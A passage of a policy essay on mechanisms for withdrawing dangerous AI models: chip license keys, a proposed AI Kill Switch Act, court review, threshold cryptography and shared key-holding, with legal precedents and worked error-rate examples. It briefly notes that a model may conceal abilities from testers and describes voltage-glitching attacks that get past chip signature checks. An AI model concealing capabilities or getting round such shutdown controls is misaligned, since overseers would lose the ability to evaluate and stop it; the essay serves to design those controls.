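The objection about complexity applies more to licenses than to stop orders. One agency might use a stop-order key a few times in a decade, on a handful of developers, and could keep it offline in between. A license key has to work all the time. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security blocks each, and every block renews its license twice a day. That comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second, so computers would have to approve nearly all of them automatically. An intruder who took over those computers could issue or block licenses without stealing the key. A license key is therefore very close to the constantly available secret that Abelson and colleagues warned about in 1997.

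Foreign distrust also applies here, perhaps more strongly than in the 1990s. Foreign buyers of Clipper devices risked American wiretaps, but foreign buyers of licensed chips would need another government's continuing permission to run their own computers. Ansari considers this, rather than the engineering, the principal objection to remote disablement. Buyers would have good reason to look for chips without the mechanism, and every such purchase would put more hardware beyond the key's reach. Officials would then lack the key where they need it most, in places where they cannot enter the building.

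CNAS reasonably replies that a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips and could agree to put the mechanism in all of them. That is true for now, but Ansari expects the opportunity to shrink as manufacturing spreads. CNAS (2024) later adds that security hardware can serve its users well, citing the iPhone module that lets only legitimate software run. But customers accept that module because it protects them from thieves, while a shutdown license mostly protects other people from the customer.

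### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act creates a backdoor

In August 2026, CyberScoop's opinion essay *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argued against a mandated switch in terms similar to those used by Clipper's critics. It calls the switch a backdoor, a deliberately built weakness that attackers will find, and warns that banks, power grids and water systems will soon depend on agents that contain it. "You don't secure a system by building a way to break into it," it concludes. The essay acknowledges that Clipper threatened confidentiality while the bill threatens availability, but argues that both make the same mistake.

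This is a good argument against giving the government a shutdown key, but H.R. 9917 does not do that. The bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown but leaves the switch with the developer, as the essay acknowledges. Developers of hosted models already have such a switch. Anthropic took two models offline in one evening, though no law required it to maintain the ability to do so, and an intruder with enough access to its systems could presumably have done the same. The bill would require companies to keep this ability in working order, which might make it a somewhat more attractive target, but it would not give anyone outside the company a new way in. That would change if rules under the act required a connection through which Homeland Security could stop a model directly.

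The essay also gets its main precedent wrong. It says the flaw found in 1994 let unauthorized people exploit Clipper's backdoor, but the flaw let users avoid the backdoor. The Greek wiretaps would have been a much better example. The essay also describes the Chip Security Act as a kill switch for chips, although the act is about locating them.

The essay is more persuasive on foreign customers, who may not want to depend on agents that Washington can order switched off. But they face that risk with or without the bill, as they learned in June. The essay's preferred alternatives are mandatory testing, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability. All three could make a shutdown less likely to be needed, but none would stop a dangerous model that is already running.

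A developer that holds the switch can also question an order before carrying it out. In June, Anthropic had more than four hours between receiving the letter and taking Fable offline, and could have used them to ask a court for a stay. If the Commerce Department had held a stop-order key, it could have shut both models down before anyone at Anthropic had read the letter.

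## The case for requiring a court order

If the law had required a court order in June, the Commerce Department would have had to go to a judge first, with evidence that Fable was dangerous.

A federal judge has the job for life and no stake in the product, so the developer's bias toward waiting and an official's bias toward revoking should both affect the decision less. Judges also hear both sides and give reasons that a higher court can check. This process would have helped with Fable, because Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Much of the dispute was about whether weaker models could do what Fable had done, and each side's experts could have argued that question at a hearing.

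Judges feel some pressure too. A judge may defer to officials who say the danger is urgent, for fear of keeping a model online that then helps someone attack a hospital.

### Where the judge comes in

A law could involve a court in three ways. With prior approval, which works like a search warrant, the agency applies to a judge and the model stays online until the judge agrees. With later review, the agency's order takes effect at once and the developer can challenge it afterward. With a court-only power, no agency can order a withdrawal, so the government, or someone the model has harmed, has to sue the developer and ask the court to order it.

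Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor California's November report requires prior approval for a shutdown. Under the California plan, a company would have to obey a shutdown order until a court reviewed it, but could contest lesser corrective orders before they took effect. This makes sense if officials save shutdowns for emergencies, but it also gives an impatient official a reason to choose a shutdown over a milder order that the company could delay.

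The Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill, also relies on review after an order is issued. A company has 48 hours after the order to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days from the order to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies.

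Counting silence as a refusal stops the Secretary from stalling, but it lets the Secretary refuse without giving a reason. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no standard for how closely judges should examine the order. They would probably apply the usual deferential test, checking whether the agency considered the relevant facts and gave an explanation that fits them. The court could still grant a stay, since nothing in the bill forbids one.

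Only the company that received the order can use this procedure. A hospital chain that depends on the model cannot, although the bill doesn't expressly stop it from suing under another law. Oddly, the bill also gives a company a hearing before it has to pay a fine for disobeying, but not before it has to take its product offline.

Another clause lets the Attorney General sue in a district court, but only over a violation of the act, such as ignoring an order or failing to maintain a way to shut a model down. The court could not order a shutdown under this clause just because a model was dangerous.

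### When the government may act before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. Courts have long made an exception for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors seize and destroy food they considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterward.

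The closest precedent for an AI shutdown order is probably *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The Court upheld a law that required inspectors to stop a coal mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The Court relied partly on the law's definition of that danger and on its provision for prompt review. A mine operator who asked for temporary relief was entitled to a decision within five days. H.R. 9917 has the same five-day period, but the Secretary can let it pass without deciding.

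Outside clear emergencies, courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much a better procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest in avoiding that procedure. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied the test to a national-security order against a Chinese-owned company that had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site. The court held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

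The same court reached a similar result in August 2026 for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". Unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must give notice, disclose the unclassified material and accept at least a written reply. But the court sent the label back to the Pentagon without canceling it. A developer could likewise win on procedural grounds while its model stays offline.

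The June order was open to challenge under these cases. Fable was already in public use, so officials could say that an attack might come at any time. But they had already been considering export controls before the release, which makes it harder to argue that they had no time for even a written exchange.

### What a restraining order requires

If the government had to sue for a shutdown, it would probably start by asking for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within hours. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge can do so without hearing the developer only if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the developer could be heard. The government's lawyer must also explain in writing any attempt to notify the developer and why the court should not require notice. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge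 can extend it for good cause by the same period.

A longer suspension during the lawsuit requires a preliminary injunction. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about Navy sonar, the Supreme Court held that the party seeking an injunction must show that it is likely to win and that irreparable harm is likely without it. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

This test works poorly for rare catastrophes. If a missed revocation would do enough harm, revocation can be justified under the decision rule from the first section even when the danger is only about 1 percent likely. A judge who follows *Winter* would refuse, because a 1 percent danger is not likely. A court-only system would therefore need Congress to set a lower threshold by statute.

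A court-order requirement would need a statute, because a judge can't order a company to stop selling something unless the company is breaking a law. For now, the government would have to rely on general laws about fraud, product safety or public nuisance that legislators wrote for other problems.

### Whether withdrawing a model restrains speech

American courts are most suspicious of "prior restraints", orders that stop speech before it happens. The leading cases are *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) and *New York Times v. United States* (1971). In the second, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If courts treated an order to withdraw a model as a prior restraint, the government would almost always lose.

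Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that requiring a mathematician to get an export license before publishing encryption source code was a prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is a form of speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

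Those cases concerned code that people wanted to publish. Anthropic keeps its weights secret, so a speech claim would have to rest on the model's answers and on people's right to receive them or to use the model in their own writing. At an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The same year, in *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok to be sold or removed from the American market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted the government's concern about Chinese access to users' data.

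A court would therefore probably uphold an order to block help with cyberattacks, because it targets something the model does. An order to take the whole model offline is harder to defend because most of what it blocks is lawful. If judges did treat a model as speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) could also be a problem for H.R. 9917. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law because it required the exhibitor to go to court, instead of requiring the censor to do so promptly and prove its case. H.R. 9917 similarly leaves it to the company to sue.

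### The customer who sued over Fable

Legion LegalTech, which built its legal software on Fable, sued the federal government in Washington on June 23, eleven days after the shutdown. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export and sanctions law. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion also argued that Fable was "informational material", which sanctions law protects from government control.

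Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case before a judge ruled on any of this. The case would have been difficult to win. It was unclear whether using a hosted model is an export, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most licensing decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency. Legion would have had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

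Anthropic did not join the suit. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. A developer that needs the government's goodwill to get its model back has a good reason not to sue, so it matters that H.R. 9917 gives customers no appeal.

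A customer can also use a court to stop a company from withdrawing its product, as happened when a restraining order delayed the revocation of some faulty website certificates.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic was already fighting the government in two other courts. Its contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted a term that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26, 2026. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress had assigned challenges under one of those laws to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two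 suits on the same day, one there and one in San Francisco.

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic files | March 9 | March 9 |
| Ruling on temporary relief | March 26, for Anthropic (17 days) | April 8, for the government (30 days) |
| Final ruling | August 27, mostly for Anthropic (171 days) | September 25, for the government (200 days) |

A lawsuit can expose weak evidence, as *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) shows. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had denied it due process. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. In it, the government mainly worried that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military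 operation, a concern that a short conversation beforehand could have cleared up. Anthropic's executives testified in writing that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed. The majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let it respond afterward. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views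 on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

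Both cases are about whom the government buys from, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. The power to take a model away from the public is different, and judges may defer to it less. But the dates still help estimate how long a court challenge would take. If Anthropic had sued over Fable on June 12 and won an injunction as quickly as it did in San Francisco, the ruling would have come on June 29, one day before Commerce actually lifted the controls. Courts can move faster when they have to. In 1971, the Pentagon Papers case went from the first restraining order to a Supreme Court decision in 15 days.

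### Expertise, deference and secret evidence

Critics doubt that judges can understand the technology, and the Pentagon dispute only partly supports them. Judge Lin needed to know whether a supplier could reach into a deployed model. Written testimony gave her a clear answer, but the government hardly contested it, so she did not have to choose between rival experts. A judge would find it much harder to decide whether a model is concealing an ability from its testers, which even researchers can't reliably tell. Federal courts can appoint their own experts, but finding one with no ties to the developer or the agency may take longer than the emergency allows.

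Judicial deference to the government is a more serious problem. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to stay the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm" and that the case raised "novel and difficult questions". It still ruled for the government, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military's AI supply during a war. H.R. 9917 would send every appeal to this court. The government would usually cite national security to justify a shutdown order, and if the judges treated a developer's losses the same way, the model would stay offline throughout the case.

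Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, is more optimistic and expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. The title of Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* suggests a useful distinction. Judges have good reason to trust the NSA's finding that a jailbreak works, since the agency has tested it, but much less reason to trust an official's account of why the government acted. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the military's needs, but accepts that national security should not end judicial review.

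Judges can read classified documents in private, which makes secret evidence less of an obstacle to requiring a court order. But the developer can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, and it is often the only party that could spot a technical mistake in that evidence. This problem didn't arise in the San Francisco case because the government filed its entire record publicly.

### A specialist court

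Congress faced a similar problem with wiretaps on suspected spies, and in 1978 it created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Chief Justice selects eleven district judges to serve on it for up to seven years. They take turns on duty, work with legal staff who know the subject, and hear the government's applications in secret, usually with nobody arguing the other side. A court like this for AI could handle classified evidence and rule at night or on a weekend.

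The record of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is not reassuring. From 1979 through 2012, it rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that this figure leaves out the changes judges demand before approving an application, and that about 24 percent of applications in one three-month period had changed substantially. That is fair, but judges can only question what they know about. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the court had approved.

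An AI court could avoid much of this. A wiretap is useless if its target knows about it, but a developer will notice when its model goes offline, so there is no reason to keep the developer out of the hearing. For classified evidence, the court could appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to argue the developer's side.

A special court for AI shutdowns might have too little to do. In 1996, Congress created a court to deport suspected foreign terrorists on secret evidence, and it received no cases in its first 25 years. Judges who might hear one AI shutdown case every few years would not become experts in the subject. It would be simpler to train a few judges on an existing court and keep one on call.

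Surveillance law also has an emergency rule that would suit AI better than the appeal in H.R. 9917. The Attorney General can start a wiretap without the court's approval but must apply for it within seven days, and must stop if the court refuses. An AI agency could order a shutdown immediately, but the order would lapse after seven days unless a judge confirmed it. The June 12 order would then have expired on June 19 unless Commerce had shown a judge its evidence. Under H.R. 9917, if Anthropic had used its full 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary had not replied, the request would have counted as refused on June 19.

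## The case for dividing the power among several key-holders

If an agency's shutdown of a model ends after seven days unless a judge confirms it, the power is already divided between two holders, because the agency cannot keep the model offline alone. An m-of-n threshold scheme extends this idea to any number of people or institutions. It requires at least m of the n key-holders, in any combination, to act together.

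Dividing the keys prevents one institution's bias from deciding whether a model is revoked. Suppose five institutions hold keys and any three can revoke the model. An official at one of them who wants to punish a company must persuade two others. A developer that holds a key and wants to protect its revenue needs two others to join it in refusing. The scheme also guards against theft and loss, because a thief who steals two keys cannot revoke the model, and if a fire destroys two, the holders of the other three still can.

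Dividing the key among several holders can stop an outsider from revoking a capability alone. But whoever controls the servers of a hosted model can turn them off without any key, so only a law or a contract can stop the developer from acting alone.

### Splitting a secret key

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret number among n people so that any m of them can recover it, but m − 1 of them learn nothing about it. Physical locks do this badly. Shamir cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

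Shamir's method works because two points determine a straight line. To split a secret among three people so that any two can recover it, a dealer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each person a different point on the line. Many lines pass through a single point, so one person alone cannot tell where the line crosses the axis.

The arithmetic is modular, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. Real systems use primes with dozens of digits, but 11 is enough for an example. Let the secret be 7 and let the dealer pick the slope 3 at random. The line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, and the shares are:

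- first holder: f(1) = 10
- second holder: f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- third holder: f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

The dealer then destroys the secret and the slope. If the second holder is away, the other two can recover the secret in three steps.

1. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the value goes from 10 to 5. That is a change of −5, which equals 6 modulo 11.
2. The line took two steps to change by 6, so its slope is 3.
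3. One step back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7.

Working alone, the first holder knows only that f(1) = 10. A secret of 7 fits that share if the slope is 3, a secret of 4 if the slope is 6, and a secret of 0 if the slope is 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven remain equally likely, and a faster computer would not help the holder narrow them down. To require three people instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

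The dealer can also issue new shares by drawing a different line through the same secret. A thief then needs enough shares from the same issue, so shares stolen one at a time over several years may be useless. The dealer can also give some people more shares than others. In Shamir's example of a company that requires three shares to sign a check, the president holds three shares, each vice-president holds two, and every other executive holds one.

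### Signing without assembling the key

In that example, the executives put their shares on magnetic cards. A machine reads the cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the check and destroys the key. Anyone who has tampered with the machine can copy the key before it is destroyed and then sign checks without the executives.

A threshold signature removes this weak moment because each holder computes a partial signature and nobody ever rebuilds the key. Using the same numbers, suppose the signature on a message is the message multiplied by the key, modulo 11. A stop order with the number 4 should then have the signature 4 × 7 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 6. The first holder calculates 4 × 10, which leaves 7, and the third calculates 4 × 5, which leaves 9. Anyone can combine these results by multiplying the first by 7 and the second by 5, then adding them. These weights depend only on which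 holders took part. The sum is 49 + 45 = 94, which leaves 6, the correct signature, and neither holder has seen the key or the other's share.

The toy version is not secure, because anyone could divide the signature by the message to get the key. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse in a reasonable time. The holders can also generate their shares jointly, so that no dealer ever knows the whole secret. The technique is mature, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes commercial services that use it to guard customers' cryptocurrency.

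A revocation scheme may not need a threshold signature. A server could store the public keys of all five holders and count how many have validly signed a stop order. This is simpler and shows who signed, which many threshold signatures do not. A threshold signature is more useful when a machine can check only one key, as in Petrie's design for a chip with a public key built into its wiring.

### The machine that checks the signature

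A stop order signed by five institutions has no effect unless the hardware checks their signatures and stops running the model. The check should be built into the chips, as it would be if a government held the key, because the developer's engineers could not easily remove it there.

One place to divide the power is secure boot, the startup check that lets chips such as the H100 run only firmware with an approved signature. The manufacturer normally approves the firmware, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests it may be feasible to transfer this authority to another party by revoking the manufacturer's key. That party could be a group of key-holders.

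An attacker may still get past the signature check without stealing any key shares. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how someone with physical access can disturb a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature. A chip without protection against this may then accept firmware that nobody approved.

One proposal would add a separate processor that monitors the AI chip inside a tamper-detecting enclosure and accepts new rules only when enough designated parties have authorized them. If manufacturers built this into new chips, those chips would displace older hardware at the frontier an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. Attaching it to existing chips, for example by replacing the part that connects them to the network, would be faster, but an attacker could detach it more easily.

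*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a more specialized device to guard a model's weights. Existing protected environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The device, so far only a proposal, is meant to prevent theft, but it could presumably also require a valid license before letting the model answer.

### Revoking by signature or by refusal

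In a default-on design, the model runs until m of the n key-holders sign a stop order. In a default-off design, m holders must sign each renewal, so n − m + 1 refusals are enough to revoke the model. With five holders and four signatures needed to renew, for example, two refusals revoke it because only three holders are left to sign.

| Five holders | Who can revoke | Who can keep the model running |
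|---|---|---|
| Default-on, 4 must sign a stop order | Any 4 who sign | Any 2 who don't |
| Default-on, 2 must sign a stop order | Any 2 who sign | Any 4 who don't |
| Default-off, 4 must sign a renewal | Any 2 who don't sign | Any 4 who sign |

Requiring four signatures therefore makes revocation hard in one design and easy in the other. A law that said only "four of the five must agree" would leave open the most important question, namely which of the two designs applies.

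The last two designs both let two holders revoke, but they treat absent holders differently. A holder who is ill or has lost a key in effect votes against revocation if the model is default-on, and for it if the model is default-off. Suppose each of the five holders independently misses one daily renewal in a hundred for ordinary reasons. If four must renew, the model will stop by accident about once every three years. If only three must renew, accidental stops will happen less than once in 250 years, but a deliberate revocation will take three refusals instead of two.

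### The two errors with five holders

The choice of m also determines how often the group makes each kind of error. Suppose five holders judge the same alarm independently. Each agrees to revoke with probability 0.1 when the alarm is false, and fails to act with probability 0.2 when the danger is real. These probabilities are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured how well such holders would perform.

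If three of the five holders must agree, a wrongful revocation requires at least three mistakes. The probability of exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five. Adding the probabilities of four and five mistakes gives 0.00856, or about 0.86 percent. The same method produces the other figures.

| Holders needed to revoke | Wrongful revocation, if the alarm is false | Missed revocation, if the danger is real |
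|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

A single holder would revoke wrongly 10 percent of the time and miss a real danger 20 percent of the time. Requiring two or three of the five holders to agree makes both errors less common, which is the best argument for dividing the power. Requiring all five to agree nearly eliminates wrongful revocation but misses two in three real dangers.

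The 41 percent in the top row is an example of a general problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg analyze in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects the rest, and each relies on personal judgment, someone takes it more often than is best. Conversely, if any one of five holders can renew a model's license alone, all five must refuse before the model stops, and the bottom row applies.

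The best number of signatures to require depends on how much harm a missed revocation does compared with a wrongful one. Suppose one alarm in ten is real. If the two errors are equally harmful, requiring three signatures gives the lowest expected loss. If a missed revocation does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful one, requiring two is better. A group could reasonably use both rules, with two signatures for a usage cap and three for a full shutdown.

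All of this assumes that the holders err independently, and they often won't. They may read the same report, consult the same experts or answer to the same superior. If all five always copied one opinion, the error rates would be 10 and 20 percent at any threshold, the same as for a single holder.

Partial copying also does a lot of damage. Suppose the five key-holders copy one opinion half of the time and judge independently the other half. If three signatures are required, wrongful revocations rise from 0.86 to 5.4 percent and missed ones from 5.8 to 13 percent. Requiring all five signatures would do little to stop shared mistakes from causing wrongful revocations, which would fall only to 5 percent, while missed ones would climb to 44 percent.

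In June, the heads of several agencies approved Fable's return one by one. They all worked for the same president, so the process only resembled a threshold scheme. An evaluator with its own access to the model would have added more protection than another cabinet secretary.

### Joint approval of training runs

The oldest current proposal for AI concerns training, not withdrawal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggested in 2024 that several parties could hold digital votes or vetoes over very large training runs, so that the chips would not start a run until enough parties had signed. In 2026, Ansari rated the idea speculative and found no prototype. Nobody has settled who would choose the signatories, how they would manage their keys, or what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

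The 2024 proposal included objections that apply equally to revocation. A veto over something so valuable gives each key-holder great power. Key-holders also need sensitive information to decide well. For example, five institutions might all have to see a jailbreak to judge whether it is serious, and each copy could leak to people who want to use it.

One possible answer is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A developer might prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without disclosing its methods. Proving in this way that a model is safe enough to keep seems much harder, because that conclusion depends on judgment rather than calculation.

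### Jointly held weights

Another approach is to divide control of the model itself. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a possible project with nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute the parts among the founders, "if technically feasible". At least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model, so any four could block it. This is meant to stop the United States, which would have 52 percent of the votes and half of the data centers, from taking over the project.

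Encryption is better at controlling when a model starts than when it stops. Once the founders have decrypted the weights and loaded them onto ordinary servers, four of them can block the next decryption but can't stop the running copy. Forethought therefore adds kill switches at the data centers and gives the leaders of every founding country access to them. If any one of the nine could use a switch alone, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of using it wrongly, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 61 percent. The note is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but the rule for using the switches deserves attention because it would pair a strict requirement for starting the model with a very loose one for stopping it.

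Other designs never bring the weights together. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant runs only part of a model, and the parts undergo coordinated changes so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. If everyone running one part withdrew, the model would presumably stop. The design is meant, however, to let participants charge for access and share the revenue. It also assumes that attackers have far less computing power than the whole project.

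Secure multi-party computation gives stronger privacy, since the participants calculate the model's answers together without revealing their inputs to one another. But it is extremely slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives a figure of about five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) for a seven-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours, and frontier models are much larger.

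*Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) proposes a financial penalty instead. A community owns a model, and anyone who wants to host it puts down a deposit. Hidden fingerprints in the model help the community detect unapproved use, and the host then loses the deposit. This may encourage an honest business to follow the rules, but it punishes misuse only after it happens and would not deter a thief who never paid a deposit.

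The closest thing to a working example is a small trial by Britain's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), they put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps its contents private even from the machine's operator. Anthropic and the institute could each approve or deny every computation, which made this a 2-of-2 scheme. The evaluation used public questions and GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone can download, and ran in under two hours. The trial shows that a company and a government can share control of an evaluation, but sharing control of a model that serves millions of people at once is a much larger engineering problem.

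### Shared control of chips

The most detailed rules for joint control come from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to their technical report. Major states would act as approvers for the rules that AI chips enforce, such as a limit on the size of a training run. In the basic version:

1. All the approvers must sign any change to the rules.
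2. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, for example three months, and a chip without a current set locks itself.
3. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

This scheme requires more approvers to change the rules than to keep the chips running. If every approver had to agree to an extension, any one of them could threaten to let every chip in the world lock unless the others made concessions. Letting a majority grant extensions reduces that danger but doesn't remove it. With three approvers, any two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

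If one approver's signature were enough to extend a set of rules, a state could agree publicly to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Requiring a majority makes this harder. Any two majorities share at least one member, so some approver would have to sign both the new rules and the secret extension. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the devices holding the approvers' keys could number everything they sign and reject any document that conflicts with one already signed.

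They also describe a fallback that would make disagreement less disruptive, though they think it would be very difficult to build into early versions. A chip with expired rules could still run small computations or models that the approvers had already accepted as safe, instead of locking completely. For example, a hospital could keep using its scheduling software while governments argued about a new frontier model.

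An individual chip could instead keep running as long as any one of several major states signed its license, so disabling it would require all of them to refuse. This would reassure a country that feared losing its computers in a dispute with Washington, but it would also let one friendly government protect a dangerous project.

None of these systems exists yet. Ansari found that researchers had proposed sharing the authority to disable chips among independent jurisdictions, but had not designed the arrangement in detail. The cryptography is comparatively easy, but the hardware still needs years of work, and the states would have to agree on who gets a key.

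### Who might hold the keys

Shamir thought threshold schemes were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate. His description is a good guide to choosing key-holders, because people who distrust one another are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

For hosted models in the United States, one plausible group would be the developer, its cloud provider, a federal agency, an independent evaluator such as METR and a retired judge. The developer and the cloud provider both lose money when a model goes offline, so they might vote together. If a stop order required four signatures, these two could block it. Requiring three is therefore a natural choice here, because no two holders could block a revocation, and neither the agency nor any other holder could force one with only one other signature.

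The evaluator and the judge would then often decide the outcome, so evaluators' dependence on developers and judges' deference to officials would matter more than usual. Separate appointments, long fixed terms, and guaranteed access to evidence would help.

Customers have a good claim to a key, but millions of them cannot easily share one. People who have never used the model but could be harmed by it are even harder to represent. International schemes face a similar difficulty, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, though they acknowledge that each additional approver slows decisions. When all holders must agree, the rules also can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant holder will accept.

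### Whether shared power dilutes responsibility

Critics of shared power can reasonably ask who is to blame when three of five holders revoke a harmless model. Each can say that two others agreed. If the group leaves a dangerous model running, each can say that the others didn't act either. Holders may also check the evidence less carefully if they expect someone else to check it.

Sharing the decision could make each holder less careful, which would cancel much of the benefit. Suppose it doubles both of their error rates, so that each of the five holders votes to revoke in 20 percent of false alarms and fails to do so in 40 percent of real dangers. If revoking takes three votes, the group wrongly revokes in 5.8 percent of false alarms and misses 32 percent of real dangers. One careful holder with the original error rates would wrongly revoke in 10 percent of false alarms but miss only 20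 percent of real dangers. The careless group would therefore be the worse choice wherever missed dangers matter most.

The doubling is as invented as the other inputs, and the procedure can be designed to counteract it. The rules could require each holder to submit a decision and written reasons before seeing anyone else's. They could also give each holder a specific duty, so that the evaluator tests the model, the cloud provider reports what depends on it and the judge checks that the order is lawful. The holders would still vote on the whole question, but none could assume that someone else had done their work for them. Operators of nuclear weapons and internet root keys have long assigned separate roles in this way.

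The choice of cryptography also affects whether key-holders can be held responsible. If they sign separately, anyone who can read a stop order can see which three institutions approved it, but a single threshold signature may show only that some three did. Responsibility is even harder to assign in a default-off design, because a deliberate refusal to renew looks the same as a broken connection. The rules could fix this by requiring every holder to sign either a renewal or a refusal with reasons, and by treating silence as a fault that the holder must explain.

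## What nuclear weapons and internet root keys show about shared control

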